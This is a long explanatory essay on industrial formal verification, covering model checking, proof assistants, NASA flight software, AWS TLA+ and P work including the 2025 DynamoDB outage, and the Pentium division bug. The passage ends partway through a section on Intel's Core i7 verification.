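# Formal verification in industry: what decades of practice show, and what they predict for AI

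## What formal verification is and what a proof covers

Formal verification means proving that a computer program or chip design meets a specification, using mathematical reasoning that a machine checks. A specification is a precise statement, in logic or another formal language, of what the system must or must never do. Most software is only tested before release, but since the 1990s engineers have made serious use of formal verification on processors, trains, aircraft, spacecraft, operating systems, compilers, cloud services and smart contracts (self-executing financial programs).

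Testing runs a program on chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input. The seL4 operating-system kernel has a full correctness proof, and its developers' paper, *seL4*, illustrates the difference with code that divides x by y if x is smaller than y and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, x = 4 with y = 2 and x = 8 with y = 16, run every line and take both branches, and both pass. The program still divides by zero when x is 0 and y is −1.

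### A lost update

A slightly larger example introduces the vocabulary used in the industrial cases. Two processes, A and B, run at the same time and share a counter that starts at 0. Each must add one to the counter by reading it into a private copy, adding one to the copy and writing the result back. When both have finished, the counter should be 2.

A state of this system is everything that affects what happens next: the value of the counter, the two private copies and the point each process has reached. Every step moves the system from one state to another, and the processor may interleave the steps of A and B in any order. Since the addition changes only a private copy, it can count as part of the write. That leaves two steps for each process and six possible orders.

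| Order of steps | Final counter |
|---|---|
| A reads 0, A writes 1, B reads 1, B writes 2 | 2 |
| B reads 0, B writes 1, A reads 1, A writes 2 | 2 |
| A reads 0, B reads 0, A writes 1, B writes 1 | 1 |
| A reads 0, B reads 0, B writes 1, A writes 1 | 1 |
| B reads 0, A reads 0, A writes 1, B writes 1 | 1 |
| B reads 0, A reads 0, B writes 1, A writes 1 | 1 |

In the last four orders both processes read before either writes, so the later write overwrites the earlier one and an update disappears.

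Tests can miss the bug even though it appears in four of the six orders, because the orders are not equally likely. Only a few instructions separate a read from the matching write, and a test may run thousands of times without the other process acting between them. Piterman and Schneider point out in *Verification of concurrent programs* that a correct run does not guarantee that another run on the same input will also be correct. Trying every order soon becomes impractical too. In *Concurrency intro*, a lecture from the university course CS 839: Systems Verification, each process increments the counter ten times in a loop, which allows about 138 billion orders. The result should be 20 but can be as low as 2. This happens when A reads 0 and stalls while B completes nine rounds. A then writes 1, overwriting B's work. B reads the 1 for its last round and stalls while A finishes, and finally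 B writes 2.

A model checker can find this fault without relying on luck. It takes a description of the processes and a property, here "when both have finished, the counter is 2", and searches all reachable states for one that breaks the property. In Piterman and Schneider's diagram, the counter without a lock has twelve states. Two of them are final, one with the counter at 2 and one with it at 1. When the tool reaches the state with the counter at 1, it returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads there, such as the third row of the table. The programmer can then use that sequence to replay the failure.

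The usual fix is a lock, which only one process can hold at a time. Each process takes the lock before reading and releases it after writing. The diagram now has sixteen states, and in the only final state the counter is 2. A model checker can visit all sixteen and confirm the property for two processes.

For any number of processes, a proof needs an invariant, which is a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. One that works here has two parts. The counter equals the number of processes that have written, and any process that has read but not yet written holds the lock and has a copy equal to the counter. At the start no process has read or written, so both parts hold. A read makes the copy equal to the counter. A write raises both the counter and the number of processes that have written by one. It cannot make another process's copy out of date, because only the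 process holding the lock can have read but not yet written. Taking and releasing the lock change neither number. So when all n processes have finished, the counter is n. Each of these arguments discharges a proof obligation, a statement that a person or tool must prove for the whole to count as verified.

Another way to specify the counter is as an abstract program in which each process adds one in a single indivisible step. The locked program refines this abstract program, meaning that the abstract program allows everything the locked program can do. The proof matches each write in the locked program to one abstract increment, and matches locking and reading to no abstract step. The version without a lock is not a refinement, because it can finish at 1, which the abstract program never does. If the code refines a design and the design refines an abstract specification, the code also refines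 the abstract specification. Large proofs often use refinement to establish functional correctness, which means that a program does exactly what its specification says on every input.

### Three families of method

Model checking is automatic once an engineer has written the model and the property. It can also check that something will eventually happen, such as "every process that asks for the lock eventually gets it". Testing cannot settle this, because a program that has hung for an hour might still move in the next minute. The number of possible states limits what model checking can handle. A system of n components with k states each has up to k^n combined states, so ten components with ten states each can produce ten billion, and an eleventh can multiply that by ten. Engineers therefore check small models, and the result holds only for the model.

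Some model checkers avoid listing every state by encoding whole sets of states as logical formulas, which they pass to programs called solvers. Solvers have become much faster, although the number of states still grows as k^n. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an account of a US military research programme on hack-resistant vehicles, cites a comparison on one machine in which the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds on 80 problems and the best solver of 2011 took about 40 seconds.

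A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, checks every step of a proof that people or AI systems write. It can handle systems with any number of states, as the invariant for n processes shows, and specifications as rich as mathematics allows, but writing the proofs takes a lot of labour. In figures collected by Fisher and colleagues, a verified implementation of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, and a companion algorithm has 407 lines of code and about 14,400 lines of proof, a proof-to-code ratio of about 35. The certiKOS hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine, has a ratio of about 9, with 2,000 lines of code and 18,500 of proof, and took one person-year of work. Some tools reduce the labour by generating proof obligations from annotations in the code and passing them to automatic solvers, so that people need a proof assistant only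 for the obligations the solvers cannot prove.

Static analysis examines the text of a program without running it and works automatically on very large codebases. An analysis is sound if it never misses an error of the kind it covers. A sound analysis has to report any such error it cannot rule out, so it raises false alarms, which are warnings about errors that cannot happen. The properties it checks are narrow. Fisher and colleagues class Facebook's analyser Infer as sound. Infer took four hours to analyse all of the company's Android and iOS code and under ten minutes to analyse a single change, but it looked only for uses of missing data (null pointers) and resources that a program fails to release. An analyser built for shared memory could warn that A and B access the counter without a lock, but it would not prove that the answer is 2.

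Many companies settle for lightweight formal methods, the partial use of these techniques without a full proof. For example, they check a model of the design or test the code against a specification that a computer can run.

### Where an error can survive a valid proof

Every formal verification method produces a result of the same form: given assumptions A, implementation I satisfies specification S. The proof does not establish that S is what anyone wanted, that A is true, or that I is all the code that will run. The tool that accepted the proof may also be wrong. The specification, the assumptions, the tools, the hardware and the unverified code must all be right for the proof to guarantee what it appears to guarantee. Together they are called the trusted computing base.

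A wrong specification is easy to produce. If S had been "the counter never exceeds 2", the program without a lock would have satisfied it in all twelve states. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives realistic examples from security software that AI coding agents wrote and a verification tool, GNATprove, checked. For SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent put two fields in the wrong order when deriving the encryption keys. GNATprove proved every obligation and the opening handshake worked, but the first encrypted packet failed against an independent implementation. The obligations ruled out run-time errors such as reading outside an array, but nobody had stated the order of the fields as a property to prove. Tests caught this fault and a second one, in an encoding routine that was right for the smallest version of an encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones.

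Sometimes the property people care about is hard to write down at all. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses several proofs of a function that pads text to a given width. The proofs concern the text's length as the programming language counts it, but users care about its width on the screen, which can differ from that length in some writing systems.

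Failed assumptions about the environment are harder to notice. The proof of the locked counter assumes that no third process writes to it. Published correctness arguments for binary search, the standard way to look something up in a sorted list, assumed that integers can grow without limit. The algorithm finds the middle of the list by adding two positions and halving the sum. On a real machine, if the list is long enough, that sum can exceed the largest integer the machine can store. Computer Things classifies this case as a wrong property but says it would fit equally well under broken assumptions. An assumption can also hold when the proof is written and fail later, when a supplier changes a service the program depends on.

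Bugs can also occur in code that the proof doesn't cover. AI agents built lean-zip, a compression library, and proved in Lean that decompressing any compressed data under a gigabyte returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing the library in April 2026, which means running it on masses of automatically generated inputs. About 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime requested n + 24. When n is close to the largest 64-bit number, that sum wraps around to about 23, and the program then tries to read n bytes into a space of 23. A 156-byte archive file could trigger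 this error.

Boundaries of this kind also cause disputes. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) gives Symbolic Software's side of one. Symbolic Software had published five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries, and a week later CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, which the post disputes. Whichever is right, users of such a library need to know which files the proofs cover.

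Faulty tools are probably the rarest cause of trouble among honest users, though they worry newcomers most. Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean pass every proof through a small core checker, called a kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel), so errors elsewhere in the tool cannot let a false proof through. *seL4* rates a relevant bug in Isabelle's checker as extremely unlikely and adds that an independent checker would take only a few hundred lines of code. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), on a large collaboration in Lean, describes such bugs as "rare but not entirely non-existent".

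In July 2026 the release notes of Lean (2026) disclosed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of a falsehood, from which any statement follows. In September Lean (2026) closed three more routes to a false proof, all of which OpenAI had found with its internal models. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have the July bug but accepted one of the September proofs. All three September exploits needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter far more for proofs from an untrusted source than for a team checking its own work. Tools that do not check their results with a small kernel require more trust. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, an analysis tool for the C language, and several in commercial tools that chip makers use to approve designs. Some of the bugs in the commercial tools could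 make a wrong design pass.

### Questions to put to a claim of verification

The phrase "formally verified" leaves all of this unstated. Five questions recover most of it.

1. Which property? Freedom from run-time errors, functional correctness and security are different results. In Philipp's collection every protocol implementation had only the first.
2. Which version of the code? The answer should name the files, the release and the configuration. seL4, for instance, publishes a list of verified configurations, because not every property holds on every platform.
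3. Down to which level? A proof may stop at a design, at source code or at the machine code that the processor runs. If it stops at source code, the compiler joins the trusted computing base.
4. Under which assumptions? These include the behaviour of hardware, libraries and other programs, and someone has to check that they still hold where the system is in use.
5. Checked by what? The answer should name the tool and its version, any second checker, and any statements that the authors told the tool to accept without proof. Most proof tools offer that shortcut for work in progress, and it can survive into the finished product.

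## Checking a design before it is built: NASA missions and Amazon Web Services

Model checking needs only a description of what a system will do, so engineers can use it before they have written any code. They can fix a mistake at that stage by changing a few lines in a document, while the same mistake in a running database or a distant spacecraft can lead to the loss of data or a mission. NASA has checked flight software this way since at least 1997, and Amazon has checked its cloud services this way since 2011. Their engineers have published enough to show what the method catches and misses.

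### From a design to a counterexample

The engineer first writes a model of the design that leaves out most of the detail. A model of a database that keeps copies on several machines might include the messages between the machines but ignore the data's contents. The engineer also decides how much happens in a single step. A model that treats reading the shared counter and writing it back as one step can never lose an update, even if the real program does.

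A model of a design should also include the environment the system will run in. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) list the events they include: network errors and repairs, disk errors, crashes and restarts, failures of whole data centres, and actions by human operators. They also write down the design's assumptions, for example that a message gets through if the channel has not failed.

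The next step is to state the properties the design must have. A safety property states what must never happen, such as losing data that the system has confirmed as stored. A liveness property states what must eventually happen, such as an answer to every request. Designs need both kinds, because a database that never accepted any data would still satisfy the safety property. A counterexample to a safety property ends in a bad state, while a counterexample to a liveness property is usually a loop that the system can repeat forever without reaching the awaited event. Checking liveness generally requires assuming that every process keeps getting a turn to run. Otherwise, the tool would report runs in which the scheduler never runs one process.

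To keep the number of states manageable, engineers set bounds, perhaps three machines, four messages and one crash. A fault that requires two crashes will not show up in a model that allows only one. Engineers raise the bounds until the search takes too long, relying on their experience that most design faults appear in small cases.

When the checker returns a counterexample, the engineer has to work out whether the fault lies in the design, the model or the property. After a repair, the engineer has to run the checker again, because the repair may also be faulty. One Amazon team had a bug that passed several design and code reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. Newcombe and colleagues recount that one of them spent two weeks learning the modelling language and writing a model, and the checker then found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but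 the checker showed that the problem could still arise by another route, and only a stronger fix passed.

### Deep Space 1

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test new technology. One of its experiments was the Remote Agent, an AI program that received goals from the ground and planned and carried out the spacecraft's activities itself. In April and May 1997, while the program was in development, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of it with SPIN, a model checker that takes models written in a language called Promela. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the work.

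The group modelled the part of the program that stops tasks from interfering with one another. A task that needs the camera on must first lock that condition in a table, so no other task can switch the camera off. A database records which conditions actually hold on board, and a background process called the daemon compares the table with the database. If a locked condition no longer holds, the daemon has to interrupt the tasks that depend on it.

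The group modeled about 3,000 lines of Lisp in 500 lines of Promela, with only a few tasks and conditions. They stated two properties. Every task must release all its locks before it ends, and whenever a locked condition fails, every task relying on it must eventually stop. The runs typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took 20 seconds at most. The human work took much longer, with about 12 person-weeks spent writing the model and another week checking it.

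SPIN exposed five errors, four of them concurrency errors and the fifth a harmless inefficiency. In one, the programmers had protected everything in a task against interruption except the release of the lock itself, so a task interrupted at that moment ended with the lock still held. Another concerned the daemon:

1. The daemon compares the table with the database and finds no problem.
2. It checks whether anything has changed in the meantime, sees that nothing has, and decides to go to sleep.
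3. Before it does so, a condition fails and the system sends a wake-up signal.
4. The daemon, which is still awake, misses the signal. It then goes to sleep without noticing the failure.

The group suggested making the check and the decision to sleep a single unit that nothing can interrupt.

The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. The next morning it failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) gives the development team's account. Two threads (parallel strands of the program) were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The team had fixed over 800 bugs in six months of simulator tests, and on the ground the two threads had run thousands of times without getting stuck. The engineers found the cause by late afternoon and wrote a patch, but the mission's managers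 decided it had not been tested enough to send. They ran a new six-hour scenario instead, which met the remaining objectives.

The Ames group then asked for the source code and gave itself a weekend to find the fault without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others turned those lines into a small Java model, which the group's new translator, Java PathFinder, converted into Promela. To keep the model small, they made the event counter return to 0 after 2, so three new events in a row would look like none. By Sunday morning, SPIN had reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

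The error was the same as the daemon's, but in a different part of the program. The code made a check and then waited, and a signal could get lost between the two steps. Some of the group had recognised the pattern from 1997 while reading the code, so SPIN only confirmed their suspicion. The 1997 result is stronger evidence for the method, because nobody knew of those errors beforehand, but it did not prevent the error in flight. According to Havelund and colleagues, programmers wrote the faulty code after the first analysis had ended, and the Ames group, which was evaluating the technique, had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole program.

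### Curiosity

Twelve person-weeks for 3,000 lines was too slow for routine use. The Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in August 2012, has software that runs 120 tasks in parallel. To check it, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a tool that extracts SPIN models directly from C code. They still modelled the larger parts by hand. For a data-management module of about 45,000 lines, they worked closely with the module's designer to write a model of about 1,600 lines. Most of these checks found subtle concurrency flaws.

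Finding the errors in one algorithm, for a queue that several processes can use without locks, took anywhere from months to seconds depending on the method. Its inventors published it with a summary of a correctness proof. A student spent months trying to formalise that proof with a theorem prover and found that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. Leslie Lamport later showed that a model checker could expose the flaws in less than two days, most of which went on writing the model. JPL's extractor and SPIN needed about 12 seconds, starting from the C code and a short test program. The months with the theorem prover also produced a proof that a corrected version of the algorithm works, which a search that finds no error in a small test program would not establish.

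JPL also restricted how programmers could write the code. The rover's flight software had to follow at most 31 rules, chosen because they addressed causes of failure on earlier missions and because tools could check them. One rule required every loop to have a limit on its repetitions that a tool could verify. Another required a minimum density of assertions, which check that a condition holds at a given point in the program. If an assertion failed in flight, the spacecraft would by default enter a safe state and wait for engineers to diagnose the cause. Four static analysis tools also examined the code every night.

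JPL checked the rover's file systems most intensively. In January 2004 an earlier rover, Spirit, had stopped communicating 18 Martian days after landing. Its file system reserved memory according to the number of files, including deleted ones. By then it needed more memory than Spirit had, so Spirit rebooted repeatedly. Each part had behaved as described, but nobody had understood how the parts would behave together. JPL decided to write its own file systems, and Groce, Havelund and colleagues explain in *Establishing Flight Software Reliability* how they tested them.

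Groce and colleagues began by trying to prove the design correct. After about three months and more than 230 theorems, they had a partial correctness result for only the function that creates a directory. Deadlines and changing requirements ruled out a full proof. They then connected SPIN to the C code. SPIN chose a file operation, called the real code to carry it out, recorded part of the resulting state, and backtracked whenever it reached a state it had seen before. SPIN worked well on six of the seven storage modules they tried it on and partly on the seventh. Three tools that translate C code into logical constraints or simplified models failed on nearly everything, mostly because they could not handle code of that size and complexity. Automated testing, some of it driven by SPIN, revealed hundreds of errors. The file systems had far too many states for a complete search, so the researchers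 call the effort a bug hunt and do not claim to have verified the code.

### TLA+ at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage, databases and computing power. Its services run on many machines at once, any of which can fail. In 2011 its engineers began to model designs in TLA+, a specification language that Lamport based on set theory and logic. TLA+ has its own model checker, TLC, and a companion notation, PlusCal, which looks more like an ordinary programming language. By 2015 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Newcombe and colleagues give results for six components.

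| System | Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Low-level network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | Three bugs, with counterexamples of up to 35 steps |
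| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | Three bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 | More confidence, but a liveness bug missed |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | One bug, and an aggressive optimisation verified |

The 35-step counterexample concerned the code that keeps DynamoDB's copies of data consistent. The code's designer, Tim Rath, had already tested it on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had written informal proofs that exposed several early bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. Running on ten machines with eight processor cores each, TLC found that a particular series of failures and recoveries, interleaved with other work, could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and long stress tests had all missed this sequence, which a tester could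 have found only by thinking of all 35 events in order or waiting for them to happen.

The lock-free data structure is the least flattering row. The checker missed the liveness bug because the engineers had checked only safety properties.

A little evidence suggests that results like these don't depend on the talent of whoever writes the model. Newcombe and colleagues mention two engineers who independently specified the same algorithm in quite different styles, and both specifications exposed the same critical bug.

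Newcombe and colleagues (2015) say that engineers at every level learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them in their spare time. That figure needs more caution, because the first people to learn a new method are often the ones most drawn to it. Marc Brooker, who also worked on the 2015 paper, looked back a decade later in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025). He and Desai say that many engineers outside the initial teams struggled to become productive with TLA+, which they attribute to its closeness to mathematics.

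### P, S3 and access policies

AWS turned to a language called P, which it has developed since 2019. Engineers use P to describe a design as a set of state machines that send one another messages, which is close to how Amazon's developers already think of their services. Teams working on S3, DynamoDB and several other major products have adopted P.

The best-known use was for a change to S3. Until 2020, a program that stored a new version of a file and read it back at once might still receive the old version. Amazon wanted every read to return the latest completed write, a guarantee called strong consistency, so it had to rework the index that records where each file is. The S3 team modelled the new protocol in P, removed several design bugs early and checked risky optimisations before building them. For Aurora, a database, engineers used P and TLA+ models to reduce the network round trips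 needed to commit a transaction across machines from 2 to 1.5.

Gains in speed are a large part of Amazon's case for the method. In *Scaling Correctness*, an episode of The BugBash podcast, Brooker argues that early work on correctness also shortens delivery times. Brooker and Desai make the same argument, but they give no bug counts for P and don't compare projects with and without it, so the 2015 table remains the better evidence.

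Their survey also covers tests of ShardStore, a storage component of S3, against an executable specification, and proofs about Cedar, a language for access rules. Zelkova, an older AWS tool, analyses the access policies that customers write. A policy consists of statements that allow or deny requests based on the requester, the action and the resource. Zelkova translates the policy into a logical formula that is true of a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. To check whether outsiders can read a company's files, Zelkova adds the conditions that the requester is outside the company and the action is "read", and passes the result to a solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula and the added conditions, they describe a request that the policy would allow. If it proves that no such values exist, the policy lets no outsider read the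 files. The formula covers all possible requests, so no one has to limit the number of users or files in the analysis. The answer depends on the formula having the same meaning as the rules that AWS applies to real requests.

### The outage of October 2025

At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs lost the ability to find DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. The service's entry in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, had become empty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to a race condition in the software that updates those entries. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces plans that list the machines to which traffic should go. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently of one another. Two of these Enactors, here A and B, collided as follows:

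1. A checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied and starts to apply it, but unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner produces many newer plans, and B quickly applies one of them everywhere.
3. B starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. A reaches the entry for the region and overwrites B's plan with its own old one. Its check is long out of date by now.
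5. B's clean-up deletes A's plan, which has become the active one, and the entry is left empty.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying a later plan, so operators had to repair the system by hand. As with the Remote Agent, a program checked a condition and acted on the result after the condition had changed.

Within weeks, people outside AWS had reproduced the fault. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, modelled one Planner and two Enactors in SPIN, which found a violation after storing about 23,000 states. In the counterexample, the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2. The slower one then makes plan 3 active, and the faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3. Restating the property as "the active plan must never be deleted" gave essentially the same result. Younas removed the fault from the model by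 making the critical steps indivisible.

For *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) had ChatGPT translate Younas's model into TLA+. The translation treated all of an Enactor's work as a single step, and the race disappeared. When Demirbas split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the race reappeared.

Both modellers knew what they were looking for. Younas acknowledges this and adds that the model rests on guesses about Amazon's internal design. Their results still show that a very small model is enough to reveal the fault. To find it in advance, an engineer modelling the automation would have needed to split the Enactor's work into steps and state that the active plan must not be deleted. Checking a liveness property, that a newer plan always eventually takes effect, might also have revealed the state in which the Enactors got stuck.

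AWS does not mention such a model, so we do not know whether anyone at Amazon had built one. The TLA+ work on DynamoDB described in 2015 concerned how the database copies data, which is a separate matter. The outage therefore does not show that a checked design failed. On the TLA+ mailing list, Felipe (2025) guessed that checking and updating the records in separate steps had worked for so long that nobody thought of it as a problem. The automation is part of the control plane, the software that configures and manages a service, and the BugBash podcast lists control planes among the places where these methods are hard to apply.

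Even a perfect model of the race would have prevented the later failures only by preventing the failure that triggered them. Engineers restored the DNS entries in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. Much of the remaining disruption began in the software that manages the physical servers behind Amazon's rented computers. That software had to reconnect to a huge number of servers at once, and the attempts took so long that they timed out, which led to more attempts. It stopped making progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of it.

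Newcombe and colleagues at Amazon had described this kind of collapse ten years earlier, in 2015. They knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that a tool could predict it, because every component may be following its design correctly while the whole system becomes too slow to use. Brooker and Desai call these collapses metastable failures, count them among the main causes of cloud outages, and say AWS increasingly uses simulation to study them. Some of the simulations reuse the TLA+ and P models, but the tools for this are still at an early stage.

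### The gap between the model and the code

Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the code matches the checked design. Newcombe and colleagues answer that they do not know. They still defend the method because code that faithfully follows a broken design is also broken, and programmers absorbed in the code are unlikely to notice the flaw. Writing a specification also forces engineers to find the invariant that makes the design work, and they can then add parts of it to the code as assertions.

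That is a good case for checking designs, but it does not answer the objection. A model can differ from the code in two ways. It may allow something that the code cannot do, in which case the engineer wastes some time on a false counterexample. Or it may leave out something that the code can do, which is much worse, because the fault stays hidden and the successful check may make people less watchful. The 1997 study of the Remote Agent was lucky in the first respect, since every error in the model was also in the Lisp code, but Havelund and colleagues admit that their informal simplifications may have concealed errors. They concluded that code will always need its own checks because it contains details that the design does not.

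JPL narrowed the gap between design and code by extracting models from the code or running the checker on the code directly. AWS instead uses PObserve, a tool from 2023 that checks whether the P model allows the behavior recorded in a system's logs. Brooker and Desai report that it works on logs from both tests and live services. It can catch code that departs from the design, but only in runs that have already happened. If the DNS automation had had a P model, PObserve could have flagged the deletion of the active plan only after the fact. Covering future runs as well requires a proof that the code refines the design, and in 2015 Newcombe and colleagues knew of no tool that could provide one for distributed systems as large as Amazon's.

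## Verifying processor designs after the Pentium division bug

Chip makers can prove properties of the code they build a chip from. Engineers write this code in a hardware language at the register-transfer level, specifying what every storage element will hold after each clock tick. Tools then turn the code into logic gates, so a proof about it comes much closer to the finished product than a check of a separate design model. Intel began such proofs for its arithmetic circuits in the mid-1990s, after a mistake in a division table cost it $475 million.

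### How the Pentium got a division wrong

Intel's previous processor, the 486, divided by binary long division, which produces one bit of the answer per step. The Pentium, released in 1993, used a method called SRT, which works in base 4 and produces two bits per step. It keeps a partial remainder p, the amount still to be divided. In each step it picks a digit q, subtracts q times the divisor d, and multiplies what is left by 4:

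new p = 4 × (p − q × d)

The digits run from −2 to 2. If one digit is slightly too large, a later negative digit corrects it, so the circuit can choose q from approximate values of p and d. It looks up q in a table of 2,048 cells, using the leading seven bits of p and four bits of d.

The remaining digits can add up to at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …, which is 8/3, so they can't correct the quotient if p exceeds 8/3 of d. When p is above 5/3 of d, only the digit 2 keeps the next p within that limit.

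The circuit should never reach the cells above the 8/3 line, and Intel filled them with 0. But Intel drew the line too low. To save time, the circuit adds up only the leading bits of p for the lookup, so it may land one cell below the right one. Some boundaries in the table have to move down by one cell to allow for this. The top boundary should have stayed where it was, but Intel moved it too. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the transistors on the chip, finds 16 cells that contain 0 where they need a 2. Only five of them can cause a division error. In 1994, Intel attributed the bug to a script that had dropped five entries.

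The best-known failing division is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. It goes wrong as follows:

1. The circuit scales the divisor to about 1.4999995, which in binary is 1.0111 followed by 17 more ones.
2. The first eight digits are right and bring the answer to 1.33374023. The partial remainder is now about 3.943, or 2.63 times the divisor, so the ninth digit has to be 2.
3. The table returns 0. The circuit subtracts nothing and multiplies the partial remainder by 4, which gives 15.77.
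4. The circuit can represent partial remainders only between −8 and 8, so 15.77 wraps around to −0.23.
5. The remaining digits correctly divide this wrong remainder. The result is 1.333739069 instead of 1.333820449.

Multiplying the wrong answer by the divisor gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small.

Only about one random division in 9 billion goes wrong, even though five of the 2,048 cells are bad. A division reaches a bad cell only if the partial remainder is almost at its upper limit and the divisor has a particular run of bits. In *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, Edelman proves that the divisor must contain six ones for this to happen. The divisor above has them directly after the four bits that the table uses.

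Intel's testers found the fault in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, noticed that his Pentium computed 1/824,633,702,441 incorrectly. Intel estimated that a typical user would get a wrong result once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, suggested it could happen every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip.

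Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, later wrote that engineers had shrunk the Pentium's division lookup table on the basis of a faulty proof, which the testers trusted. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects this story because the 486, from which the table supposedly came, had no such table.

### Proving an arithmetic circuit correct

Floating-point arithmetic, the computer's version of scientific notation, has an unusually clear specification. The IEEE 754 standard of 1985 requires a basic operation to return the exact mathematical result, correctly rounded to a number the format can hold. For a multiplier with inputs S1 and S2 and output W, the main requirement is W = round(S1 × S2). Testing every input is infeasible because two 80-bit operands allow 2^160 combinations.

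Symbolic simulation covers many inputs in one run. An ordinary simulator puts a 0 or a 1 on each input wire and calculates the output, while a symbolic simulator puts a variable on the wire and calculates a formula. For a circuit that adds two bits a and b, one run yields "a or b but not both" for the sum and "a and b" for the carry, which covers all four input combinations. The tool then compares these formulas with the ones the specification requires. Intel's tool stores formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are identical for formulas with the same meaning.

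The diagrams can grow too large for any computer to handle. One remedy is to mark signals that don't matter to the property as unknown. If the property still holds, it holds whatever values those signals take. Another is to split the problem into cases. Before adding two floating-point numbers, a circuit has to shift one of them by the difference between their exponents. Fixing that difference in each run makes the diagrams much smaller, but someone must also prove that the cases cover every possible input.

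The proof for multiplication has to be split further because a formula for the whole product is unmanageable. *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* (Schubert, 2003) describes how Intel's engineers did this for the Pentium 4. They used symbolic simulation to prove that one part of the circuit forms the right partial products (the rows added up in long multiplication) and that the other part combines and rounds them correctly. These results are about strings of bits, so the engineers then used a theorem prover to show that the results imply the corresponding statements about numbers, and that those statements together imply W = round(S1 × S2).

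Division repeats the same step many times, so proving it correct requires an invariant. For a divider like the Pentium's, the invariant would include the condition that the partial remainder p stays between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor d. An engineer trying to prove that every step preserves this condition would have got stuck at the table cells with the missing 2s, however rarely a real division reaches them.

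### Proofs at AMD and Intel

AMD, Intel's main competitor, began using the theorem prover ACL2 soon after the Pentium affair. J Moore and Matt Kaufmann, two of ACL2's developers, worked with AMD's Tom Lynch to prove that the K5 processor's division program rounds correctly. David Russinoff then verified the K5's square root, and later multiplication, division and square root for the K7, sold as the Athlon.

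Intel's Itanium processor leaves division to software. At Intel, John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to prove that the division algorithms the company recommended to programmers were correct, and this work led to faster versions of some of the algorithms. The proofs assume that the chip carries out each instruction correctly, which has to be verified separately.

The Pentium 4, launched in 2000, was the first Intel processor on which engineers used formal verification widely during development. The whole validation team grew from 10 people to about 70, most of whom wrote and ran tests. The team simulated more than 200 billion clock cycles, which a 1 GHz chip would run in about four minutes. The project logged 7,855 logic bugs before the first chips came back from the factory, of which formal verification found just over 100.

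That small share included some of the most dangerous bugs. Schubert counts 18 critical ones, among them a rounding error in multiplication, a wrong carry in addition and a deadlock in which the processor lost valid data. Random operands would have triggered the multiplication error about once in 5 × 10^20 attempts, making it more than 50 billion times rarer than the Pentium's division bug. By 2003 nobody had found a design error in the parts of the chip that the team had formally verified.

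### Replacing tests with proofs in the Core i7

Intel used proofs in addition to a full testing programme on the Pentium 4, but for the Core i7 it used them in place of most testing of one large component, the execution cluster. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes the project. The execution cluster carries out the computations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations into which the processor breaks each program instruction. The team used simulation for early checks and some stress tests, but dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list every interesting situation and run random tests until most of them have occurred.

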